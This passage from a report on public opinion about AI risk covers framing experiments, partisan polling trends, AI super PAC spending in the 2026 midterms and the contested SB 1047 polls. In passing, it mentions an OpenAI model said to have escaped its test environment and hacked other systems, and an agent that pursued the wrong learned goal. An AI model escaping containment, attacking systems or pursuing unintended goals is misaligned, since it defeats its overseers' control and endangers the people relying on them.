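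Trippenbach and colleagues offer psychological explanations, including that people avoid thinking about their own death and underestimate exponential growth. They acknowledge that nobody has directly tested these explanations on AI. They also point out that Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked with the May 2023 statement and barely changed during the Bletchley summit, while searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until news of suicides linked to chatbots in August 2025. Searches reflect curiosity, which is at best a rough guide to what people would campaign for.

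More recent tests suggest that a persuasive message can mention catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups in July and August 2026, in which participants recorded their reactions as they listened. The version that worked with conservative and liberal men and women began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children. It then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only after that turned to future catastrophes.

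These focus groups did not use random assignment, so they cannot show how much each part contributed. The escape also gave the speakers a real event to describe, which messages about loss of control had mostly lacked in 2024 and 2025, so experiments from those years may underestimate how strongly people would respond to the subject now.

### Why people can believe a warning and do little about it

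In the Zurich experiments, Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction made people think AI was more likely to cause a catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues tested several warnings about AI and found that people considered extinction the least compelling. Both findings can be right, because a person can come to think extinction more likely and still care more about losing a job next year.

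The experiments that measured both beliefs and policy views point in the same direction:

| What participants read | Change in beliefs or reasons | Change in policy views |
|---|---|---|
| Article on AI's dangers (seven-point scales) | Expected effects of AI: −0.80 | Importance of federal regulation: +0.21 |
| Text on AI's energy use (−100 to 100) | Expected effect on the environment: −29 | Support for stricter rules: +5 |
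| Politician's warning about jobs (percentage points) | Share naming job losses as a concern: +12 | Share wanting politicians to intervene: +7 |

In each case, the warning changed beliefs about AI more than it changed what people wanted governments to do. The comparison is rough, because a one-point shift may be harder to produce on one question than on another. Support for regulation was also fairly high before participants read the warning, which left less room for it to rise.

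In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, a fearful text about AI catastrophe raised their sense of danger the most, but a hopeful one did more to raise support for regulation. The hopeful text also made people more confident that regulation would be effective, and they may need that confidence as well as a sense of danger to support it. The fearful text had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development, so the more persuasive approach may depend on the policy.

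People who want a policy may not act to get it. In the survey by Battiston and colleagues, almost 43 percent of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 percent of all participants signed one on the website. The researchers could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so they could not tell whether any statement affected actual signing. Trippenbach and colleagues heard in focus groups that people worried about their jobs but saw retraining as their own responsibility. Messages about jobs, the strongest theme in the message test, might therefore produce more private worry than political action.

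Effects can also fade. When Battiston and colleagues interviewed 2,991 of their participants again about two months later, the groups no longer differed in their views on policy. This fits with the Dutch panel study, which did not detect any effect of ordinary differences in news tone on people's opinions of ChatGPT. The effect might last longer in readers who see similar stories every week, but an experiment with a single text cannot show that.

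### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment on AI appears to have shown some people a story about the substance of a safety law and others a story about the politicians fighting over it. Existing studies do not test this difference because they vary the risk described or the speaker. Headlines about extinction and biased software can both have an issue frame, and changing the speaker from a scientist to a journalist does not make the story about anyone's motives.

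A test could use the stories about the fictional Senate bill. One group would read the opening about testing AI models, and another the opening about the committee vote. The remaining paragraphs would be identical and would explain what the bill required, so that any difference between the two groups' opinions came from the opening and not from missing facts about the bill. A third group would read an opening that mixed the two, and a fourth would read nothing. The stories should leave out the politicians' parties. Researchers could then add party labels in a separate version to measure how much difference they made.

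Researchers would need to ask readers separately how dangerous they think AI is, whether they think regulation would work, how much they trust companies, and how much they trust politicians, since strategy stories could affect each of these differently. An open question about how an AI system might do harm without anyone intending it would show whether readers had learned anything about alignment. A second interview a few weeks later would show whether the differences lasted.

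Such an experiment would also need to let some participants choose which headline to open, to test whether strategy coverage attracts people who would otherwise read nothing about policy.

The experiment would not need to be very large. If the effect were about 0.3 standard deviations, close to the average in Zoizner's meta-analysis of strategy coverage, it would need around 175 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. For an effect of 0.1, it would need nearly 1,600 people in each group, or about 6,300 in all. Battiston and colleagues surveyed almost twice that total.

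## Party signals and whether AI risk became partisan

By early 2026, Americans' trust in AI companies, and in the government's ability to regulate AI, had divided along party lines. As of mid-2025, worry about AI in daily life had not yet split by party, although Republicans and Democrats had been moving in opposite directions. Donald Trump's return to the presidency in January 2025 probably explains more of these changes than how reporters framed AI, but nobody appears to have tested the two explanations against each other.

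### How a story about conflict passes on a party cue

A report that Democrats support an AI safety bill and Republicans oppose it gives readers a party cue, even if they never learn what the bill does. Reporters cannot pass on such a cue until the parties have taken positions. Coverage of SB 1047 could not easily divide readers by party, because prominent Democrats were on both sides.

Opinion on AI risk can become partisan quickly. A president who takes a side gives supporters a reason to agree and opponents a reason to disagree. Politicians can also link a new issue to an existing dispute, so that voters already know which side their party is on.

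### What divided legislators over the first state laws

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), studied this process in American state legislatures. They emailed 7,355 legislators in December 2021 and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states. They also followed four cases of AI regulation through hearings and votes:

| Case | What the law did | How legislators voted |
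|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Opened software that assesses defendants before trial to public inspection | Unanimously in favour |
| Illinois, 2019 and 2021 | Required employers to tell applicants if AI reviewed their interview videos, and later to report applicants' race | Both parties in favour, then some Republicans against |
| Colorado, 2021 | Required insurers to test their pricing systems for discrimination | Along party lines |
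| Colorado, 2022 | Restricted facial recognition in policing and schools | Democrats in favour, Republicans divided |

Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can trigger a partisan split. One is how a policy's supporters define the problem. Supporters of an Idaho bill first argued that the software it covered could be racially biased, and opponents denied it. The Republican sponsor then stressed that nobody could see how the software weighed its evidence. The legislature dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias, and the bill passed unanimously.

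Party differences also depend on the policy tool. Illinois Republicans accepted a duty to notify job applicants, but some objected to requiring employers to report data on race. In the survey, 67 percent of Democrats preferred formal regulation to looser supervision, compared with 38 percent of Republicans.

Another trigger is which groups take part in the debate. Insurers and business groups opposed the 2021 Colorado bill, civil rights and consumer groups supported it, and no academics testified. A year later, six academics supported the limits on facial recognition, and the Republicans split. Industry sometimes supports regulation. The trade group for bail insurers helped draft the Idaho bill because the software threatened its members' business.

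The last trigger is the policy area that politicians attach AI to. Among legislators, 18 percent of Republicans thought that the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 51 percent of Democrats. On self-driving cars, which neither party had claimed as its issue, the figures were 31 percent for Republicans and 28 percent for Democrats. Jacobson and colleagues call the search for a favourable policy area "subsystem shopping".

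The survey provides weaker evidence that the parties agree than that they disagree. It found no significant party difference on whether to start regulating AI immediately, which 65 percent favoured. But with only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, it could easily have missed a gap of less than about 18 points. Only 2 percent of the legislators replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. The researchers also looked only at laws that passed, which excludes any bills that failed because of a party fight.

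All the data come from 2019 to 2022, and none of the laws dealt with advanced AI risk. For that risk, some of the four triggers suggest the parties would agree and others suggest they would divide. Neither party is associated with the problem of losing control of a machine, and academics are prominent among those warning about it. Both facts should help keep the parties in agreement. But a federal office with the power to block a new model is the kind of formal regulation that divided legislators. Politicians could also present the same bill as consumer protection or as a handicap in competition with China, and each description would appeal to a different party.

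### Opposite movements behind a level average

Pew Research Center's report on its 2025 survey breaks down answers to a question about AI in daily life by party. Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* gives figures for confidence in government and companies. Both count independents who lean towards a party as members of it.

| Share of Americans who were… | Date | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
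|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% |
| | June 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| Not confident that the government can regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| | February 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| Not confident that companies will develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| | February 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

General concern fell by only two points between 2023 and 2025 because Republican concern fell by nine points while Democratic concern rose by five, and the two groups are of similar size. Partisan changes offset each other even more closely on distrust of companies, which was 59 percent nationally in both years.

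Democrats' concern had been growing for longer, from 31 percent in 2021. Republicans were then about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mostly concerned, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). Tech Brew called the near-equal figures of 2025 "a rare consensus", and Mahoning Matters also described a consensus. But the two parties' trends may only have been crossing, and later figures by party would be needed to show whether they stayed together.

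Age could explain part of the change. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* shows that between 2023 and 2025 concern rose by five points among adults under 30, who lean Democratic, and fell by seven among those aged 50 to 64. But concern fell more among Republicans than in any age group, so age cannot explain all of it. Some people may also have switched parties between the surveys while keeping their views on AI.

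Republicans and Democrats have also grown further apart in how they rate AI companies. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, a ranking of well-known companies that Axios (2026) published in May, OpenAI scored 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, compared with a one-point gap in 2024. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta, TikTok and X had also widened. In the same poll, 44 percent of Republicans and 35 percent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year.

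Some coverage overstated this division. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Democrats had "almost no favorable view" of AI companies. But the ranking placed Anthropic 15th of 100, and the parties' scores for it differed by only one point, so Democrats must have rated at least one AI company fairly well.

### What could have moved the parties apart

The change of president best explains why Democrats overtook Republicans in doubting that the government could regulate AI. People tend to trust a government more when their own party runs it. In 2024, under Joe Biden, Republicans were 16 percentage points more likely than Democrats to have this doubt. By February 2026, under Trump, Democrats were 13 points more likely to have it.

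Democrats do not seem to have lost faith in regulation itself. In March 2025, Pew Research Center found that 54 percent of them trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, while 36 percent trusted the United States. Among Republicans, 33 percent trusted the European Union and 54 percent trusted the United States. Party loyalty cannot explain everyone's doubts, though. A 2026 CBS News poll found that independents, like Democrats, did not expect government policy to ensure the appropriate use of AI, while Republicans were divided.

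The swing on companies was smaller, at 13 points, and a change of president explains it less directly because the president does not run them. The companies' closeness to the administration may help explain it. Trump had embraced the industry, and Axios suggested this might be reassuring some Republicans.

Anthropic offers a rough test of whether closeness to Trump created OpenAI's 12-point gap. Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. If closeness to Trump was the cause, Anthropic should have a smaller gap or one in the Democrats' favour, and its gap was much smaller. But Anthropic was new to the ranking in 2026, so its scores before and after the dispute can't be compared. The widening gaps for Meta and X also suggest that many people were judging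 the technology industry's politics rather than the safety of AI.

The effect of party leaders' statements is harder to separate from that of the change of president, because the most prominent statements came from the new administration. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI Safety", and then spoke about opportunity. If Republicans took their lead from such statements, those most attached to Trump should hold views closest to his.

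Trump voters were divided over AI priorities, according to Politico's May 2026 article *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda*. Among those who identified with his MAGA ("Make America Great Again") movement, 42 percent put safe and well-regulated AI first and 42 percent put beating China first. Among his other voters, 54 percent put safety first, even if China developed AI faster. This difference is consistent with voters following Trump's cue, but it would also appear if people who already cared most about beating China were more likely to join his movement.

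News framing is the weakest explanation for the fall in Republican concern. Up to October 2024, right-wing outlets wrote about extinction and loss of control somewhat more often than left-wing ones did, which should have worried their readers more. The outlets may have changed their coverage once Trump was in office, but no published count shows this. Framing could explain more of the rise among Democrats. YouGov found that worry about extinction had grown among liberals, which could be a response to alarming news but could also reflect distrust of a president who wanted faster development.

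Republicans may still have heard Trump's message through the news, so one who became less worried after he praised the industry could have been responding to both the president and the coverage. An experiment like the one with the fictional Senate bill could help separate the two influences if one version of the story included the president's position.

### Republicans against Republicans

Republicans were divided over Trump's opposition to state AI laws. Politico reported that Senator Marsha Blackburn had defeated fellow Republican Ted Cruz's plan for a ten-year moratorium on such laws. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed Trump's efforts to override them. In Utah, the White House fought an AI safety bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, who complained about "an unelected federal bureaucrat" discouraging states from acting.

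A Republican in Florida or Utah could therefore find a party leader on either side. This may be one reason Trump's preference for deregulation had not persuaded most of his voters. Only 13 percent wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI, and they split evenly, 42 percent to 42 percent, on whether AI's benefits outweighed its risks.

Competition with China divided the parties more than the danger of AI did. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a later Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They disagreed about whether the country should slow down to reduce that risk if it might then fall behind China, and Trump's voters in particular wanted to keep the lead.

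In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 17 percent of Republicans and 9 percent of Democrats thought the United States was more advanced than China in AI, while more people in both parties thought China was ahead. The race metaphor seems to divide people more over how much the race matters than over who is ahead, so it can make a safety bill partisan even when voters in both parties accept that the danger is real.

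Neither party clearly owned the issue of AI in the last weeks of the midterm campaign. On 15 September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a New York Times/Siena poll in which slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats to handle AI. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage. Differences in samples and wording could explain the contradiction. Each headline presented one party as ahead on AI, even though the result depended on the pollster.

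### AI money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies' executives and investors funded much of the campaign over AI regulation. They backed candidates in both parties through super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, put the total at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

The two main networks were Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future wanted light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. Its donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, backed by Anthropic, wanted stronger safeguards. Each network had one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. NBC News reported that Leading the Future supported Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission.

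Voters could not tell from a candidate's party which network would support that candidate. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Leading the Future had spent only on Republicans in Texas by mid-March, and that American Mission accounted for more than three-quarters of AI groups' spending on congressional races there. Groups aligned with Public First supplied the rest. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that AI and cryptocurrency companies had put millions of dollars into Democratic primaries in Illinois and often lost.

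The most expensive race was also between Democrats. Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, was seeking the Democratic nomination for a Manhattan seat in the House. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that the two networks spent $21.3 million for and against Bores, while Fortune (2026) put the AI groups' total at $27 million. Sledge and Fortune may have counted different groups.

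Bores, the target of Leading the Future, lost to Micah Lasher, who told the companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's loss doesn't show that Democrats had rejected it.

The networks' advertisements gave voters few cues about AI. According to Political Bytes (2026), they rarely mentioned the technology and focused on subjects such as immigration and health care. In Illinois, some advertisements praised Democrats for voting for the Affordable Care Act. Viewers would have needed a news report about the funding to learn that the advertisements were connected to AI policy.

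Clearer party cues came late. In South Carolina's Senate race, the Democrat Annie Andrews called her Republican opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline". On 29 October, five days before the election, *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) reported that Democrats were spending $4 million on advertisements in four contested House districts to test whether anxiety about AI would move voters against Republican incumbents. The advertisements were an attempt to make AI a party issue, but $4 million was small compared with the $79 million that the super PACs spent on both parties.

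### Winners, losers and what voters wanted

Many reports on the campaign focused on who was winning. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) described victories for three Republican candidates whom Leading the Future had supported. Its headline presented the wins as OpenAI's, although the super PAC's money came from Brockman and several investors outside the company. The Hill's *Battle over AI regulation hits the airwaves ahead of midterms* (2026) used military language. The day after the election, *Time* published Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026), which had an alternative headline for sharing, "The Winners and Losers of AI's First Big Election".

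These are prominent examples, but nobody has yet counted how much of the campaign coverage took this form. Some coverage was careful. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) cautioned that candidates were not clearly winning or losing because of AI alone.

The two networks' win rates were poor evidence of what voters thought about regulation. CNBC reported during the primaries that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had won, with two results still to come. Public First's candidates had won every race except Bores's. Voters' policy preferences cannot explain both records, since the networks backed opposing policies. White (2026) argues more plausibly in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that super PACs can raise their success rates by supporting candidates who are almost certain to win. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI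 groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

The general election changed the two networks' win-loss records but didn't make them a better guide to voters' views on AI. Leading the Future's allies spent $4.8 million on Graham, who lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But Stan also reported that, in the closest races, most Republicans supported by either network lost. Democrats won control of Congress that night, and a Republican could lose for many reasons unrelated to AI.

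Two polls taken around the election give very different impressions of how much AI mattered, but both can be right, because an issue can be a major factor in a vote without deciding it. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster quoted in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), said that only 1 percent of voters named AI as what drove their vote. Exit polls reported in *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) showed that AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters.

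Local votes give a more direct measure of opinion on data centres. Opponents of development won 40 of the 41 local ballot contests that Mills described. These contests probably took place where opposition was already strong, so they do not represent the whole country. But in the CBS exit polls, most Republicans also opposed having a data centre built in their area, despite Trump's enthusiasm for building AI infrastructure, and they still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

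Disputes about data centres are only loosely connected to advanced AI risk. Someone can vote against a data centre over its effect on electricity bills and have no opinion about whether AI models might escape human control. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said at a *Newsweek* event that voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing" to do with AI. He said they felt that the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control.

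## What people understood, and what oversight they supported

In national polls since 2023, far more Americans have wanted stricter AI regulation than looser regulation. Nobody knows how many of them understand alignment, because no published survey appears to have tested this. The closest evidence comes from surveys where people explained their views in their own words.

### Reasons in people's own words

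In early June 2023, days after scientists and executives signed the statement on extinction, Rethink Priorities, a think tank that advises charities and their funders, asked Americans whether they agreed with it. Of those surveyed, 59 percent agreed and 26 percent disagreed. The think tank later asked a new sample about the statement and the reasons for their answers. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* covers the 31 percent who disagreed in that second survey, or about 330 people, judging from the percentages. Some gave more than one reason.

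| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of harm, for instance because it has no feelings | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3% |

The most common answers don't show a misunderstanding, since someone can know all about alignment and still think nuclear war is more urgent. But one person wrote that AI "will only do as programed", and others thought it harmless because it has no consciousness or emotions. The coin-collecting agent needed neither consciousness nor emotions to ignore the coin, and nobody had programmed it to do so. Another person said they didn't understand why a dangerous AI "cannot just be shut off", a fair question that news stories about the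 statement could have answered.

Only about 4 percent of the whole sample rejected the statement because people would control AI or because AI was incapable of harm, though others may have believed the same without writing it down. Rethink Priorities did not formally analyse the answers of people who agreed with the statement, many of whom just repeated that AI was risky. The survey therefore cannot show whether people who agreed with the statement understood it better than those who rejected it.

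A German government telephone survey of 1,506 people, conducted the same month, has a similar limitation. Interviewers asked respondents who saw AI as a risk to say why. *Understanding support for AI regulation* grouped answers about loss of control with those about loss of autonomy and freedom, so the same category could include people who feared a machine with the wrong goal and people who feared state surveillance.

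To test whether people think of AI unprompted as an extinction risk, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Britain to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. From the survey, which ran from 31 July to 2 August 2024, it estimated that 9 percent of British adults would name AI, compared with 58 percent for climate change and 42 percent for nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction. Earlier surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory had found 7 percent in the United States and 11 percent in the Netherlands.

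When YouGov offered Britons a list of causes in 2023, 17 percent chose AI. The open question should have produced higher figures than the list, because most people named three causes, while YouGov's respondents chose about two on average. The figure for climate change was 20 points higher, but the figure for AI was lower, at 9 percent. This suggests that many people find the danger plausible when a pollster mentions it but rarely think of it themselves. Some may also have left AI out for fear of looking silly. The 9 percent includes anyone who wrote "robots", so it measures what came to mind rather than how well people understood the risk.

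### Why other measures cannot stand in for understanding

Polls usually measure worry, awareness or self-rated knowledge. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans how much they felt they knew about AI. The share answering "a great deal" or "a good amount" barely changed, from 47 percent in April 2025 to 45 percent in March 2026, even though the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37 to 51 percent.

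Even if people felt knowledgeable about AI, that would be weak evidence that they understood it. Someone who uses a chatbot every day finds out what it does well and where it makes mistakes, but not what goal it has learned. Having heard of ChatGPT is even weaker evidence. By the autumn of 2023, 88 percent of the Dutch panel had heard of it, but they could have seen the name in a headline about homework.

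One question in the Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey came closer to asking about alignment. From May to July 2023, the nonprofit research group asked 1,099 American adults whether they trusted that an AI's creators could control "all current and future versions" of it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) scored "no" as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7, and reported an average of 4.84. That figure seems to be a copying error, because it is identical to the figure for a different question and does not fit the paper's overall score for trust in the industry. The overall score implies an average of about 3.4, which means that "no" outnumbered "yes" by roughly 20 percentage points.

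Many Americans therefore doubted that developers could control AI, but the survey did not cover their reasons. They may have thought the companies were careless, or expected hackers to steal the models.

A proper test would also have to separate understanding the argument from accepting it, because experts disagree about it too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports what AI experts named as the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). One said the misconception was that the danger comes from rogue AI rather than from slow damage to society. A member of the public who gave that answer should not fail the test if they could explain the rogue AI argument.

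### Pauses, bans and a regulator in 2023

People can have a reasonable view on oversight without understanding alignment, just as they can want drugs tested without knowing any chemistry. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults about a pause on certain kinds of AI research, telling them that some technology leaders had called for one and that others disagreed. It estimated that 51 percent of adults would support the pause and 25 percent would oppose it. YouGov had found 58 to 61 percent support with three other wordings, one of which mentioned more than 1,000 signatories. Support varied by up to ten points with the wording and the sample, but supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one each time.

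The other proposal, for a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, had 70 percent in favour and 21 percent opposed. In January, a Monmouth University poll with very similar wording had found 55 percent in favour and 41 percent opposed. The pause letter appeared between the two polls, but the pollsters also recruited people differently, so the letter may not have caused the difference.

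In the same poll, 72 percent said they worried little or not at all about AI in daily life. Rethink Priorities warned that its poll, like any on a new and complicated subject, could have picked up "pseudo-opinions", which people invent because someone asked.

The AIMS survey went further and asked about bans. People rated their agreement from 1 to 7, with 4 as the midpoint:

| Statement | Average |
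|---|---|
| "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" | 4.90 |
| "I oppose government regulation that slows down AI development" | 3.40 |
| "I support banning the development of artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans" | 4.66 |
| Support for a global ban on data centres large enough to train such systems | 4.64 |
| "AI is likely to cause human extinction" | 3.86 |

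On average, respondents leaned towards a ban on superhuman AI but against the view that extinction was likely. People can want a ban without expecting extinction, and might see no reason to take the chance. But the averages are not far above the midpoint, and some people tend to agree with any statement they read. An average of 3.40 on opposing regulation is equivalent to 4.60 on supporting it, so this tendency may have added around 0.15 points to the figure of 4.90.

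### Demand for regulation from 2024 to 2026

Later, pollsters mostly asked whether the government should do more. Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for AI regulation, cites a YouGov poll from September 2024 in which 72 percent wanted more regulation of the AI industry, up 15 points from a similar poll a year earlier.

Quinnipiac asked whether "the government is doing enough to regulate the use of AI", while the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount". The survey company SSRS interviewed 1,330 adult citizens for Annenberg's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, and Annenberg's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds a summer survey of 1,320 people, most of whom had also taken part in the first. The most recent figures come from *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most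 Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project.

| Poll | Want more regulation | Satisfied, or want less |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, April 2025 | 69% (not doing enough) | 15% (doing enough) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 65% (too little) | 26% (about right), 8% (too much) |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | 74% (not doing enough) | 13% (doing enough) |
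| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 68% (too little) | 22% (about right), 8% (too much) |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | 66% (more) | 12% (less) |

These polls agree to an impressive degree, given how differently the pollsters worded their questions and what interests they had. Annenberg called the demand for regulation bipartisan, and majorities in both parties did answer "too little". But Democrats were more likely than Republicans to give that answer, by 24 points in the first survey (77 percent to 53 percent) and 22 points in the second.

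Some people who were optimistic about AI also wanted more regulation. In the first Annenberg survey, 43 percent of those who expected AI's effect on the country to be very positive thought the government had done too little. But none of the questions in the table mentioned a cost or a particular law, so respondents could have been thinking of deepfakes, electricity bills or extinction.

The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, did ask about control in a poll. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China, so people were not just calling everything important.

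### How two polls on SB 1047 got opposite results

In the summer of 2024, supporters and opponents of California's SB 1047 each had a poll in their favour. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for government action against catastrophic AI risk, surveyed 1,000 Californians on 9 July. AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) described a bill that would make companies "conduct safety tests" and hold them liable for catastrophic harm if they "did not take appropriate precautions". It then presented supporters' warnings of cyberattacks and biological weapons, and opponents' complaints of "fear mongering" and "needless" red tape. Of the respondents, 59 percent supported the bill and 20 percent opposed it.

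A month later the California Chamber of Commerce, a business group that opposed the bill, promoted a poll of 1,005 likely voters. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) found that 28 percent supported the bill and 46 percent opposed it. Before answering, respondents read that AI could bring the state $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million jobs. They then read that the bill would create a new agency "to determine how AI models can be developed", and that small startups could face fines of tens of millions of dollars for not following "orders from state bureaucrats". The only argument they saw was that such rules might drive companies and jobs away.

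The Chamber's question was much more misleading. The American Prospect pointed out that the bill applied only to developers who spent more than $100 million on training a model, which was more than anyone was then known to have spent. Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, said the poll described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". The Chamber replied that the wording came from the bill. AIPI's July survey also mentioned a new division to oversee developers, so the Chamber had at least not made up the agency.

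AIPI's wording was fairer but not neutral. Its description of the bill mentioned liability for companies that cause a catastrophe through carelessness, which is hard to object to, but left out the cost of compliance. When AIPI asked about parts of the bill separately, 74 percent supported safety measures for advanced models, but only 53 percent supported the division that would enforce them, and 34 percent were unsure.

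After criticism of its polls, AIPI wrote another with Dean Ball, a researcher who was sceptical of regulating AI. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* mentions audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general, and gives opponents' argument that the bill could concentrate power by harming open-source AI. These are the main results from 2024, including other polls that The American Prospect and AIPI's *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes* report:

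| Date | Who commissioned or promoted the poll | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill | 77% | Not reported |
| 9 July | AIPI | 59% | 20% |
| Early August | AIPI | 65% | 25% |
| 9–12 August | California Chamber of Commerce | 28% | 46% |
| Late August | AIPI | 70% | Not reported |
| 13–14 September | AIPI with Dean Ball | 62% | 25% |

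The September result is the best estimate of support for SB 1047, because a critic of the bill had agreed to the wording. It suggests that most Californians would have backed the bill after reading a short, balanced description. Few would have formed that view without reading one. In July, 34 percent of respondents could not say whether Governor Newsom should sign the bill, even after reading about it.

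The September poll also asked the 1,018 voters to choose between the two sides' arguments and then to choose again after learning who was on each side. The supporters included Elon Musk, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and most of the state legislature. The opponents included the Democrats Nancy Pelosi and London Breed, San Francisco's mayor.

| Voters | Sided with supporters / opponents: arguments only | Sided with supporters / opponents: arguments and names |
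|---|---|---|
| All | 54% / 28% | 48% / 33% |
| Democrats | 61% / 24% | 50% / 32% |
| Republicans | 46% / 35% | 47% / 38% |

Support fell by 11 points among Democrats and hardly changed among Republicans, as one would expect if Democrats were following Pelosi's cue. But the arguments changed along with the names, and everyone answered the questions in the same order, so the comparison was not an experiment.

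Some coverage reported the polls as news about who was ahead. According to The American Prospect, the Chamber got its poll into Politico's California newsletter before publishing the full results, although the newsletter mentioned that other polls disagreed. Politicians cited polls too. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had four AI bills that year, told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that the subject was "polling at astronomical rates". Readers who saw only the percentages could not have known that the Chamber's respondents had judged what was almost a different bill.

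### Why broad support can be shallow

Most people want more regulation of AI, but few treat it as a priority. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1 percent of voters named AI as the country's biggest issue and 3 percent as the second biggest, compared with 29 and 17 percent for the cost of living. On election day, about four in ten voters put the economy first and about three in ten the state of democracy, according to the Associated Press poll in PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026).

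Polls that ask about AI alone get very different results. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports that 81 percent of voters thought it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for regulating AI and protecting jobs. The question combined those two goals, and respondents did not have to choose between that plan and one for health care.

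Politicians face less pressure over AI because voters give it low priority. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6 percent of the senior congressional staff surveyed named AI and data centres among the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in the midterms. In AIPI's July 2024 survey, 47 percent of Californians said a representative's support for SB 1047 would make no difference to their vote. A legislator who opposed the bill to please a donor might have expected to lose few votes over it.

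Support for oversight can be real even if few people name AI as the country's biggest issue. Hardly anyone names aviation safety, yet a government that abolished aviation safety rules would face public opposition. Opinions about AI are also fairly stable. Annenberg asked the same people twice, four months apart, what effect they expected AI to have on the country. Their answers had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept their place relative to everyone else and 0 would mean that there was no connection. People who invented their answers on the spot would not have been so consistent. Annenberg did not publish this correlation for its question on regulation.

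### Demanding rules from a government people doubt

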